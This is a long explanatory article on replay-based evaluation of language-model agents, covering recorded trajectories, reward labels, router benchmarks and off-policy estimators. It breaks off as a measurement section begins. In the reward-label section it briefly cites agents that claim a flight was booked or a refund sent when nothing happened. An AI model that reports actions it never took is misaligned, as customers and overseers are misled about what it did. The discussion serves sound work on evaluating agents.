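# Replay in place of live runs: what reward labels from recorded language-model behaviour can and cannot show

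## What replay is, and where a reward label comes from

Replay means playing back recorded parts of an earlier run of a computer system instead of generating them anew. AI developers use it to score *agents*, which are language models that choose an action, such as a database query, receive an observation, and then choose again. A complete run of an agent takes time and money, and some of its actions have effects outside the test, so developers often compute scores from recordings instead. Whether such a score matches the one a new run would have earned depends on which parts are replayed and which are generated again.

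### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent calls a tool to look up the order, which returns a price of 40 dollars and a delivery date nine days ago. The agent then fetches the shop's refund policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods within thirty days, up to the price paid. It calls the payment tool to refund the 40 dollars, receives a confirmation, and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

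The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is its *trajectory*, and the part before a chosen step is a *prefix*. The prefix of the payment call, for instance, contains the customer's message, the two lookups and their results. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that pick a model for each call an agent makes, writes the loop as Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ ‖ [aᵢ, oᵢ]. Here Mᵢ is the message history before step i, aᵢ is what the model writes, oᵢ is what the tools return, and ‖ appends the new items to the history. The model's input at every later call therefore includes what the earlier calls produced. If the agent had looked up the wrong order, its input would have contained a different price when it chose the payment amount.

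A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, written π(a | h). In practice it is a model together with its prompt and settings, since changing any of these changes the probabilities. The same agent with the same history may fetch the refund policy on one occasion and ask for a photo of the lamp on another. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state, each action moves it to a new state with some probability, and the agent sees only an observation of the result. The shop's payment ledger is part of the state, and the confirmation message is an observation of it, so a log of messages records the confirmation but not the ledger.

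A *reward label* is the score attached to an action or a trajectory, such as pass or fail. It comes from a grader, which may be a piece of code, another language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes a refund case that uses several graders. Code checks that the refund has gone through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the amount was at most 100 dollars. A language model applies a written rubric, which includes whether the answer is based on the policy text that the tool returned. The guide also distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader that read only the messages would pass a support agent that promised the 40 dollars and never sent them.

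### Four parts that can be live or recorded

In a *live run*, the model under test produces all its actions and the environment responds to them. Such a run contains model outputs, tool results, user turns and a grading step. An evaluator can either generate each of these or read it from a file.

A recording contains text that a model wrote earlier or actions that a person took. Asking the model again seldom produces the same run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), which presents a recording tool for agents, lists three reasons: model inference is not reproducible bit for bit even at the setting meant to remove randomness, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs.

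Recorded tool results may not match what a new agent requests. If a file holds the answer for order 4417 but not for order 4418, the evaluator has to decide what the agent gets when it asks about 4418. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) calls for an explicit rule for such cases, because a canned list of responses is not enough once the agent asks different questions. Recorded user turns have the same weakness, though it is less visible. A live user, either a person or a second language model playing the customer, can answer the agent's question. A recorded user sends the old reply whatever the agent has just asked, so a new agent that asks for the delivery address may receive a photo of a lamp. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between static evaluation on fixed inputs and interactive evaluation with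 users.

An evaluator can also reuse an old verdict or run a new grader over an old trajectory. For example, applying a stricter rubric to a recorded refund from last month gives a new label for the same behaviour.

### The main designs

Combinations of these parts make up the designs in common use.

| Design | Model outputs | Tool results and user turns | Grading | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
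| Full replay | Recorded | Recorded | Live or recorded | The original run, and any ordinary code that runs again between its recorded parts |
| Lookup of collected answers | Recorded, one answer per model and query | Usually none beyond the query | Recorded | The answer a model gave on the day of collection |
| Next-step scoring on a recorded history | Live for one step | Recorded | Live, against a reference action | Agreement with the reference after a history that someone else produced |
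| Live model with recorded tools | Live | Recorded | Live | The model's behaviour in a frozen copy of the world |
| Stitching of two logs | Recorded, from two models | Recorded | Recorded | A mixed run that never took place |
| Branching from a recorded prefix | Recorded up to the branch, live after it | Restored up to the branch, live after it | Live | A real continuation of a run that another model, or an earlier run, began |

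In most of these designs, the *logging policy*, which produced the recording, differs from the *target policy*, whose live performance the evaluator wants to know. A replayed reward can equal the live one only under certain conditions. One is *support*, which requires that the logging policy sometimes took each action the target policy would take.

For full replay, Chawla and Koul have developers mark the points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Their tool saves the input and output at each point and later returns the saved output without calling anything. The code between those points does run again, on real inputs. Whatever lies behind them does not. One of the six recorded failures in their benchmark is a refund whose size came from the order identifier, which for the lamp would mean 4,417 dollars instead of 40. The repair is a cap on the amount.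 When Chawla and Koul played back every marked point, the test failed the faulty tool, the repaired tool and a harmlessly edited version alike, and it did so for all six failures, because the old unsafe result came back whatever the new code contained. (Their own remedy, cut-point replay, runs chosen points live and plays back the rest.)

Lookup comes from research on routers, programs that send each request to one of several models to save money. *RouterBench* (2024) collected responses from eleven models on eight datasets, together with quality scores, so that anyone could test a router without running a model. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) extends the idea to more than 400,000 instances from 21 datasets and 33 models. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) accepts the method for single questions, since the question stays the same whichever model the router picks. This covers a customer who asks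 only how long the refund period lasts, but not the refund itself, because the model chosen for the order lookup affects what the model chosen for the payment will read.

In next-step scoring, a model receives a *recorded history*, a prefix that a person or another model wrote, and supplies one action. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this method to phone apps in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. The model sees the reference actions and screenshots so far and predicts the next action. In their own dataset, a predicted tap counts as correct if it lands inside a box that the annotators drew. In the shop example, a model that asks for a photo where the reference run fetched the refund policy scores zero, though a sensible clerk might also ask for one. Qu and colleagues state that the method assumes the model stays on the reference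 path, and that a history someone else produced, without the model's own reasoning, is an adequate substitute for the history the model would have had. They also offer a "semi-online" variant, which puts the model's own action and reasoning into the history wherever its prediction matched the reference.

Running a live model with recorded tools goes further, because the model produces a whole trajectory. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) first let an agent pursue a goal on live tool servers. From each successful run, they extract the effects that any correct solution must produce, then test other models against the saved tool results. A model may reorder independent calls or make extra ones, but a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so a route that the original agent never took counts as a failure. Although the model generates every action afresh,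 the run falls short of a live one because the environment does not respond to those actions.

Stitching uses separate logs to estimate what would have happened if one model had taken over from another mid-run. Suppose a shop has complete logs of a small and a large model handling the lamp complaint, and wants to know how the run would have gone if the small model had done the lookups and the large one had handled the payment. The evaluator takes the first part from the small model's log and the rest, or only the final result, from the large model's. In the version that Gonuguntla tests, the large model's logged result on the task is the prediction for the switched run. Nobody ran this combination, and the large model's log may depend on a policy lookup that the small model skipped.

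*Branching* lets a new model continue live from a chosen step in a recorded run. Gonuguntla's procedure starts a fresh copy of the software environment, executes the recorded commands up to that step, and gives the new model the recorded messages. Comparing each branch with a *control branch*, which continues with the original model, separates the effect of switching models from chance variation in *divergence*, meaning where a new run first departs from the recorded one and how the two differ afterwards. The procedure depends on *replay fidelity*, which is how much of the original run, including hidden state, the replay reproduces. Gonuguntla checked 11,702 re-executed commands and found that 99.99% gave the same return code, the number by which a command reports success or failure. This is strong evidence about the commands, but somewhat weaker evidence about everything they left on disk.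 The resulting label comes from a live continuation, but it scores the two models' combined run rather than what the large model would have done alone from the customer's first message.

### Deterministic grading is a different matter

A deterministic procedure gives the same output for the same input. Writers on agent evaluation apply the word to both graders and replay, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A unit test, a small program that checks whether other code works, is a deterministic grader. SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from the software site GitHub, runs such tests on the code an agent writes. The agent may well have worked live, and if it tries again and writes different code, the same tests may give a different result.

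Yang and colleagues built a benchmark with a live track and a replay track. In the live track, called dynamic, a router picks a model at every call of a working coding agent, and the official SWE-bench tests determine whether the agent solved the task. The replay track, called static, consists of 970 recorded prefixes, each with a stored label for the cheapest class of model that suffices at that step. The router names a class, and arithmetic over the stored labels and token costs gives the score within milliseconds. Both tracks score SWE-bench tasks mechanically, without a language model as judge. The static track counts as replay because no agent ever takes the step that the router ordered. Its labels come from real executions, in which Yang and colleagues put a cheaper model at one step and ran the task to its end, but other systems produced those runs at another time.

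A *replay label* is a reward label that comes from replay, without a live run of the system it is taken to describe. The grader can be mechanical, like a unit test, or variable, like a language model that grades an old support conversation differently the second time it reads it.

### Reconstructing a run and executing it again

Researchers use the word "replay" in different ways. In *VST*, a system in which several agents search for trading signals, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) use it to mean reconstructing a trajectory from its stored tokens and states, and they say explicitly that the agents do not run again. Khatchadourian uses it to mean nearly the opposite, a repeated execution under stated conditions followed by a comparison with the records. He distinguishes a "live rerun", which calls the tools again, from a "controlled replay", which gives the agent frozen tool responses.

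In the lamp example, reconstruction returns the recorded conversation and the recorded 40 dollars every time. That is useful to an auditor but doesn't show what the agent would do next time. Running the agent again draws a new sample from its policy, so it may ask for the photo this time.

A third method, between these two, is to run the surrounding code again and feed it recorded outputs. Chawla and Koul point out that this works as long as each recorded output depends only on the recorded input. A step that reads a clock or a database breaks that condition. Suppose the shop's code checks the thirty-day limit against the current date, and nobody recorded the date of the original run. In a replay two months later, the same order falls outside the limit, and the code rejects a refund it originally allowed.

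### Where the technique came from, and why people use it

Programmers had this problem long before language models. A fault that appears once in a hundred runs is hard to study, so they record the run in which it appears. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla as an aid to debugging the Firefox browser. It records everything that crosses the boundary from the core of the operating system into a program, and later runs the program again with those inputs. During replay, rr supplies the recorded effects of opening files instead of opening them again. The method relies on processors being mostly deterministic, so that the same inputs lead to the same computation. Language models, as people usually serve them, can produce different outputs from the same input, so tools for agents put the model outside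 the boundary and record its output as another input.

Web developers use a simpler form of replay in VCR, a library for the Ruby programming language. The first time a test runs, VCR saves the website's response to a file, and on later runs it returns the saved response. The test then passes even when the site is down, but it can also keep passing after the site has changed, so VCR can be set to re-record at regular intervals. Developers can choose how closely a new request must match a recorded one, and the same choice arises for every recorded tool an agent uses. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) applies a looser form of *record and replay* to agents. Its system records a user's actions and generalises them into an "experience" that an agent can reuse, rather than playing them back exactly.

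The most obvious reason to replay recorded runs is to save time and computation. Yang and colleagues note that testing every way to assign n candidate models to m steps takes nᵐ runs. With their pool of eleven models, the lamp refund, which takes four model calls, would take 14,641 runs for one customer. Even Gonuguntla's much smaller set of branches, covering six paired comparisons, took about 900 runs. In *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, Mudasiru (2026) records agents' network traffic and plays it back with no outside connection. Across 250 replays, the median time per step fell by 98.3%. Chawla and Koul replay all six of their failures in 3.5 milliseconds without a model call. However, their benchmark uses fixed outputs in place of a model from the start, so the figure describes the playback machinery and doesn't show how well it would reproduce runs with a commercial model.

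Where the tools read live data, comparability is a stronger argument for replay than speed. Kamiński and colleagues reran 246 of their recorded trajectories on the real servers, and only 33% of the recorded effects came back identical. Almost all the other completed calls succeeded but returned something different. Two models tested a month apart on those servers would have faced different tasks. Recorded results give both models the same task, but they test the models on outdated data.

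Replay also avoids side effects. A replayed payment call moves no money, so a developer can repeat the lamp refund after every change to the code. A live test needs a dummy payment account, and somebody has to reset its ledger between runs.

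## When a replayed reward equals the live one

Before a shop lets a new agent refund real customers, it wants to know how often the agent would get such cases right. That number is the expected reward of the target policy in live runs. Write τ for a trajectory, g(τ) for its reward label, and P_π(τ) for the probability that a live run of the policy π produces τ. The value of the policy is then

v(π) = Σ P_π(τ) · g(τ), summed over all trajectories τ.

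The live reward is an average over customers, the model's random choices and the environment's responses. Replay estimates it from trajectories that another policy produced.

Because the agent and the environment take turns, the probability of a trajectory is a product with one factor for each turn. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set this out for decision problems in general. For an agent that starts from a task x and has the history hₜ before step t, the product is

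P_π(τ) = p(x) · Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ), multiplied over all steps t.

The policy terms π(aₜ | hₜ) give the probabilities of the model's actions, and the environment terms p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) give the probabilities of the responses from tools and users. Suppose the model looks up order 4417 with probability 0.9, then fetches the refund policy with probability 0.8, pays 40 dollars with probability 0.95, and always closes with the same message. If the tools always answer the same way, this trajectory has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

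The probability of a log recorded under a logging policy b follows the same formula, with b in place of π. Nobody can write down the environment terms for a real shop, because they depend on things like customers' moods. But as long as the environment has not changed, these terms are identical in both formulas, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other.

### Four premises and how each can fail

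*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills, lists the conditions under which one can determine the value of a decision from agent logs. Applying these conditions to replay and adding one for the grader gives four premises: support, an unchanged history, an environment that responds as recorded, and an unchanged grader.

The support condition fails if the logged agent always refunded immediately and the new agent always asks for a photo first. Even ten thousand recorded refunds would not show how customers react to that request.

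An unchanged history means that the target policy would reach the recorded prefix on its own, as often as the prefix appears in the log. Suppose the logged agent always fetched the shop's refund rules before paying. Given a prefix that includes the rules, the new agent pays the right amount every time and scores 1. Run live, it fetches the rules only half the time, and without them it wrongly refunds the postage too, so its live value is 0.5. The log must also include whatever guided the logging policy's choices, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If a human clerk could see fraud warnings that the log omits, and refunded only customers without one, the recorded refunds will look safer than refunding everyone would be.

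The environment has to respond with the same probabilities as before, but it doesn't have to give the same response each time. If a payment service has always failed one call in ten, a log of many runs will include failures in about that proportion, even though any single run shows only a success or a failure. If the service started to fail after the recording, the old data won't show the change, however much of it there is.

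Changing the grader causes the least trouble, because the shop can regrade the stored trajectories if it saved what the new grader needs. For example, a grader that inspects the payment ledger can't grade a trajectory if the shop saved only the messages.

### Tables that hold every answer

One-off questions avoid most of these difficulties, since no earlier action can alter the history. Support also holds with a complete table such as that of *RouterBench*, because the table contains the answer from whichever model a router picks. If a router R assigns model R(x) to query x, its estimated quality is the average of the recorded scores q(xᵢ, R(xᵢ)), and its estimated cost is the average of the corresponding recorded costs. A router that chooses randomly between two others with fixed probabilities needs no new data, since its expected cost and quality are weighted averages of theirs. The benchmark's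 baseline, the "Zero router", is a mixture of this kind. It uses the blend of models with the best average quality for a given price, regardless of the query.

The main remaining error comes from having only one answer per model and query. A model that answers a question correctly seven times in ten has either a 1 or a 0 in the table. These errors average out over many queries. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), which reuses the RouterBench data, sets aside about 3,600 prompts for testing. With right-or-wrong scores, the standard error of an average over that many prompts is at most 0.5/√3600, or 0.8 percentage points. The differences between routers are also small. When *LLMRouterBench* evaluated ten methods in the same way, most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

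Errors stop averaging out when someone uses the same table to pick the best model for each query. RouterBench reports the score of an "oracle" that takes, for each query, the model with the best recorded answer, or the cheapest of them if several tie. If eleven models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the table holds at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 1/2¹¹, or 99.95%. The oracle therefore scores almost 1 on such questions, although no live router could average more than 0.5. Real models are less independent and often repeat their answers when rerun, so the true inflation is smaller. Still, LLMRouterBench attributes the large gap between routers and the oracle mainly to routers failing to find the right model, and a table with one answer per model for each query cannot show how much of that gap is due to luck.

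Zhang describes a related error. Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed half the time on every task, and a developer runs each version three times per task and counts the tasks on which the new version did worse. The new version will appear worse on about 34% of tasks, although the two are equally good on all of them. Adding more tasks makes this figure more stable but doesn't correct it.

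A formal test can show that an apparent lead is backed by little evidence. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao replayed frozen answers from Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks to compare policies for generating an answer under a time limit, such as replying at once or sampling several attempts. An answer earned credit only if it was correct before the deadline. The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that one policy has no advantage over the other. The stake starts at 1, and if the hypothesis is true, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can check the result and stop at any time. Different policies led on different tasks and deadlines, but the highest stake at the end of any comparison was 3.675. In that comparison, the two policies got different results on only three of 120 prompts. Allowing for every comparison in the study would have raised the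 threshold from 20 to 1,440.

Even for single questions, the environment can change between the recording and a live run. RouterBench includes 800 queries from a search company's users, and some of the systems that answered them search the web. Their stored answers about the news depend on what was online when they were recorded, so a router that sends the same query to the same system a year later will probably get a different answer.

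Complete tables also let researchers simulate a router that learns while it works. A deployed router receives a reward only for the model it called, which makes routing a *contextual bandit* problem. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (Tsai and Tran, 2026) fed 36,497 RouterBench prompts to a learning router in 20 batches. For each prompt, the router picked one of eleven models and received that model's recorded reward, which combines quality and cost. Its average reward stayed around 0.59 to 0.61, against 0.51 to 0.53 for a rule that minimises cost, and it spent about a third as much as a rule that always takes the highest quality. Because the reward for one query does not depend on the model chosen for the previous query, this simulation is as sound as a lookup for a fixed router. It does assume that poor answers would not change what users ask next.

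In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran ten newer models on 5,000 RouterBench prompts and trained routers on the resulting table, again revealing only one reward per prompt. On RouterArena, a separate benchmark, these routers scored between 69.81 and 70.74, close to the 70.31 from sending every query to a single cheap model. Routers that learned from all ten rewards per prompt scored 73.54 and 74.05. However, Bao and colleagues fitted these routers to RouterArena's own prompts, so the gap reflects both complete feedback and prior exposure to the test, and they present the two scores as diagnostic only. The router they submitted learned from complete feedback on other prompts, with no feedback from RouterArena, and scored 72.08.

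### Random logs and matching events

Most logs contain only the answer that the user received. If we test a new router on such a log by averaging the rewards for queries where it would have picked the same model as the old router, the result can differ from its live value. Suppose half of a shop's queries are easy and half are hard, and its small model answers 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly. A router that always uses the small model then has a live value of 0.70. But if the old router sent the small model 90% of the easy queries and only 10% of the hard ones, the matching queries are mostly easy, and their average reward is 0.90.

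Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, avoid this by making the log random. They worked on Yahoo's front page, where an algorithm chooses which news story to feature for each visitor and a click counts as a reward of 1. An earlier paper, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), sketched the method as an alternative to a simulator, whose modelling errors would carry over into the score.

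For some visitors, the site picks one of K stories uniformly at random and records the visitor's features, the story and whether the visitor clicked. To test a new algorithm, the evaluator goes through these events in order and gives the algorithm each visitor's features. If the algorithm picks the story that the visitor saw, the evaluator counts the click or its absence and adds the event to the algorithm's history. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the event and leaves the history unchanged.

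This gives the right answer on average because the logged story was a random draw. The chance of a match is exactly 1/K for every visitor, whatever the algorithm has learned so far, so the matched visitors are a fair sample of all visitors. Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that any sequence of T events has the same probability in the replay as in live traffic, provided that visits are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The result therefore covers algorithms that change as they learn, as well as fixed rules.

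With K options to choose from, the evaluator keeps one logged event in K on average, so it needs an average of KT events to collect T matches. Li and colleagues had about 40 million events with some 20 stories available at any moment, which leaves around two million matches. A shop that picked one of eleven models at random for each query could use about one query in eleven, and its customers would get randomly chosen models while it built the log. For a fixed policy, the typical error is proportional to √(K/L), where L is the length of the log.

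A longer log may not make replay more accurate for a learning algorithm. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that chooses between two stories based on a feature of its first visitor, which is equally likely to take either of two values, and then shows the chosen story forever. Everyone clicks one story and nobody clicks the other, so the algorithm's expected reward is 0.5. Each replay returns 0 or 1, however long the log is, and only averaging over several replays brings the estimate close to 0.5.

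Li and colleagues also had live traffic to check against, which is rare. Over ten days, one group of visitors saw stories chosen by an existing algorithm while another group saw random ones. Replaying the algorithm's choices on the random group gave click rates close to the live ones, both for individual stories and for each day. However, the premises did not hold exactly. Visitors in the live group repeatedly saw the same winning story and probably grew less likely to click it, so Li and colleagues counted repeated views as one. Editors' rules also sometimes forced a story onto the page, and nobody had logged when. In tests of learning algorithms, these rules changed the live click rates by a factor that varied from day to day. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the ratio of replayed to live clicks was the same for different algorithms. They plotted pairs of algorithms' daily ratios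 against each other, where a slope of 1 would mean equal distortion. The slope was 1.019 for two simple algorithms and 1.113 for a simple one and a more personalised one. Replay was evidently better at ranking these algorithms than at predicting their individual click rates.

### Weighting events by their probability

The method also works if the old router chose at random with known but unequal probabilities. The evaluator keeps the matching events and weights each by 1/p, where p is the probability with which the old router made that choice. In the shop's log, only one hard query in ten went to the small model, so its answer to a hard query counts ten times, and an answer to an easy query counts 1/0.9 times. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70, which is the live value. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the inverse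 propensity score. The estimate has little bias when the evaluator knows the probabilities well, but small values of p produce large weights, and a few events can dominate the result.

The direct method instead fits a model that predicts the reward of any action, then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take. The estimate is stable, but errors in the predictions carry over into it. Dudík and colleagues combine the two methods in a *doubly robust* estimator. Every event contributes the predicted reward of the new policy's choice. When the recorded action matches that choice, the event also adds a correction of (actual reward − predicted reward)/p, where p is the probability that the original policy would choose that action.

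In an example log, the old router selected between two models by fair coin toss. The new router would always select the first, which succeeds 70% of the time. With plain weighting, an event contributes 2 if the old router selected the first model and it succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The average contribution is 0.70 and the variance is 0.91. With a predicted reward of 0.7, an event contributes 0.7 if the old router selected the second model, 0.7 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.3 if it selected the first and that model succeeded, and 0.7 − 0.7/0.5 = −0.7 if it selected the first and that model failed. The average is still 0.70, but the variance falls to 0.42.

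The doubly robust estimate gets its name from how its errors combine. If the reward predictions are too high by Δ and the assumed probabilities are off by a fraction δ, its bias is the average of Δ · δ, which is small if either the predictions or the probabilities are accurate. With predictions 0.1 too high, probabilities off by 10% and a true reward of 0.8, the direct method is wrong by 0.1, plain weighting by 0.08 and the doubly robust estimate by 0.01. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimate had a lower error than plain weighting. They knew the logging probabilities exactly, so the experiment tested only protection against bad predictions.

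Predictions can also replace missing rewards while a router is running. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) let a router call one model and fill in predicted rewards for some related models it did not call. They treat each prediction as the true expected reward plus a fixed bias for that model and bounded noise, then estimate the bias and subtract it. Their proven limit on the router's losses grows with the noise, so they also offer a version that runs a second learner on real rewards only and adjusts how much it relies on each learner. Their analysis again relies on the support premise, because it requires every model to keep some minimum chance of selection.

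### Five steps, one match in 100,000

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, carried the weighting over to runs of many steps. Each recorded trajectory receives the weight

w(τ) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) / b(aₜ | hₜ),

the probability of its actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. The environment terms have cancelled. Given the four premises, the average of w(τ) · g(τ) over the log has the live value v(π) as its expectation. On paper, this solves the replay problem for agents.

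In practice, importance weighting tends to give unusable estimates. Suppose the logging policy chooses among ten equally likely actions at each of five steps, and the target policy always takes one particular action. The chance that a recorded run matches the target policy throughout is 1 in 100,000, so a matching run receives a weight of 100,000. With 20,000 recorded runs, there is an 82% chance that none match, in which case the estimate is zero. If one run matches and it passed, the estimate is 100,000/20,000 = 5, even though the maximum reward is 1. The method is unbiased but useless with this many runs, since collecting a hundred matches would take about ten million.

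An agent that writes free text has far more than ten possible actions. The evaluator can count two differently worded messages as the same action, but must then assume that the customer, and the model at later steps, would react to both the same way. The method also needs the logging policy's probabilities, which Precup and colleagues observed may be unknown for complex agents.

Statisticians have several ways to control the weights. Precup and colleagues weight each reward only by the steps that led up to it, which helps when rewards arrive during the run but not when an agent receives a single pass or fail at the end. They also consider dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards but introduces some bias. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) point out in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*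 that when a doubly robust estimator is normalised this way, its expected value with one recorded run is the logging policy's performance, and it moves towards the target policy's as runs accumulate. A developer with a short log may therefore believe that the new agent performs about as well as the old one only because the estimate is still close to the old agent's performance.

Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

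Vₜ = V̂(hₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(hₜ, aₜ)).

Here rₜ is any reward at step t, and ρₜ is the ratio π/b for that step alone. Q̂ is the predicted future reward after an action, and V̂ is its average over the actions that the target policy might take. For an agent with one final label, Q̂ is a forecast of whether the run will pass. The formula starts from the forecast and corrects it using what happened next, for as long as the recorded actions match what the target policy would have done. In the example with ten actions, nine in ten recorded runs depart from the target policy at the first step, so ρ₁ is zero and they contribute only the forecast. The estimate is therefore close to the direct method most of the time, but the rare run that matches to the end still adds a very large correction.

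Jiang and Li note that the variance of ordinary importance weighting easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. Good forecasts reduce the variance that comes from the random choice of actions, but not the variance that comes from the environment, so the total can stay large even with perfect forecasts if tools or customers behave unpredictably. Thomas and Brunskill's best method, MAGIC, blends a purely predictive estimate with a weighted one to minimise the expected squared error. In their simulations, its squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier methods. Those simulations had known logging probabilities, which an agent log may lack. Zhang also stresses that such estimators still depend on an adequate history, support and the right policy for the rest of the run.

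The last of these conditions is easy to overlook. If a run is given an ending recorded from another model, the result is the value of continuing with that model's habits from that model's history. Gonuguntla measured how far this value is from the live reward when one model takes over from another.

A recorded run can be as informative as a live one, or more so, if the evaluator can choose how to record it. In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) derive the logging policy that minimises the error of the estimate and show that it can give a more accurate estimate than running the target policy itself. For example, if a new agent refunds the wrong order once in a thousand cases and the loss is large, a logging policy that makes this mistake more often measures the damage with fewer runs, once the results are reweighted to correct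 for the difference. The ideal logging policy depends on quantities unknown in advance, so Hanna and colleagues search for a good one step by step.

### Actions that the log never contains

Many production systems choose actions deterministically. A router with a fixed rule sends every refund to the same model, and a scripted agent always fetches the policy before it pays. The logging probability is then 1 for one action and 0 for every other, so the ratio π/b has a zero denominator wherever the new policy takes a different action. Thomas and Brunskill remark that the support condition "typically precludes" a deterministic logging policy. The exception is when the new policy takes the same actions, and the average recorded reward then estimates its value directly.

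No formula can determine from the log alone how well an action would have worked if the agent never took it. Suppose two shops have agents that always refund at once. If asked for a photo, every customer of the first shop would send it and be satisfied, while every customer of the second would leave and complain to the bank. Neither agent has ever asked, so the two logs are identical. Any method that computes the value of asking from the log must therefore return the same value for both shops, and it will be badly wrong about at least one. A predictive model does return a value for the photo request, but that value comes from the model's assumptions, such as that asking for a photo resembles asking for an address.

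### Worst-case bounds

What a log can still provide, without assumptions about unseen actions, is a range. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a live agent would stay on the recorded path in a share m of its runs, and that its average reward in those runs is r. Call its unknown average reward in all other runs u. Then

v = m · r + (1 − m) · u.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the value lies between m · r and m · r + (1 − m). With m = 0.4 and r = 0.8, the range is 0.32 to 0.92. If the shop's current agent has a live value of 0.7, the replay does not show whether the new one is better or worse.

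Two common shortcuts turn this range into a single number. Counting every departure from the recording as a failure gives 0.32, the bottom of the range. Dropping the departing runs from the average gives 0.80, which is correct only if the agent does equally well off the path. Outside knowledge can justify a narrower range. If the shop had good reason to think that the agent succeeds at least half the time off the path, u would lie between 0.5 and 1 and the value between 0.62 and 0.92. The shop could instead measure u on a sample of live runs.

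To estimate m, the evaluator gives the new model each recorded prefix, finds the probability that the model takes the recorded next action, and multiplies these probabilities together. If tools and users always respond the same way to the same actions, the product is the probability that the new model follows the recorded path to the end. The evaluator has to call the model but doesn't have to transfer any money.

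The range is 1 − m wide, whatever the value of r, so the live value can be known to within 0.05 only if the agent stays on the path in at least 90% of its runs. This is difficult when runs are long. An agent that agrees with the recording 95% of the time at each step completes a five-step path in 77% of its runs, which leaves a range 0.23 wide. Over fifty steps, it stays on the path in fewer than 8% of its runs, and the range covers 92% of the scale.

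## What happens when a change alters the rest of the run

The worst-case range is narrow only for an agent that usually stays on the recorded path, so a developer needs to know how soon real agents leave it. A change early in a run can alter everything that follows, including the result the grader scores.

### From one changed action to a different run

The argument against replay assumes that an agent's action determines what it observes next, and that changing the model, prompt or tool changes at least one action. If both assumptions hold, the log after the first changed action describes a run that would not have happened. Suppose the old agent fetched the refund policy, but the new one asks the customer for a photo. The log continues with the policy text and contains no photo. In Gonuguntla's terms, replay assumes an open loop, in which the recorded observations arrive whatever the agent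 does, but an agent works in a closed loop, in which its actions affect what it observes.

Either premise can be false. A payment tool that returns the same confirmations faster does not change what the model does, and a cheaper model will often choose the same action as an expensive one. A change to the closing message comes too late to affect anything else in the run.

Even if both premises hold, the reward may stay the same, because many different trajectories can earn the same pass-or-fail label. For example, an agent that asks for a photo before refunding the 40 dollars passes, just as the old one did. The premises imply that the recorded trajectory is wrong for the new agent, but only live runs can show how often the recorded reward is also wrong.

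### How quickly agreement runs out

Suppose that at each step the new policy picks the recorded action with probability p, as long as it has agreed with the recording so far. Step k of the log is then still valid with probability pᵏ, because all k choices must match. Over a continuation of T steps, the expected share of steps before the first divergence is

(p + p² + … + pᵀ) / T = p(1 − pᵀ) / (T(1 − p)).

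With T = 20, a policy with p = 0.9 would keep about 40% of the log, and one with p = 0.99 would keep about 90%. With T = 50, they would keep 18% and 78%.

The formula treats two commands as different even if they do the same thing, and it doesn't account for runs that diverge and later return to the same state. It also assumes that p is the same for every task and step, but some tasks leave little choice about what to do next.

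### Nine hundred runs with a fork in them

Gonuguntla measured divergence in coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-4B as the small model and Qwen3-14B as the large one. Both models were compressed and ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Each run was limited to 50 steps and used temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token.

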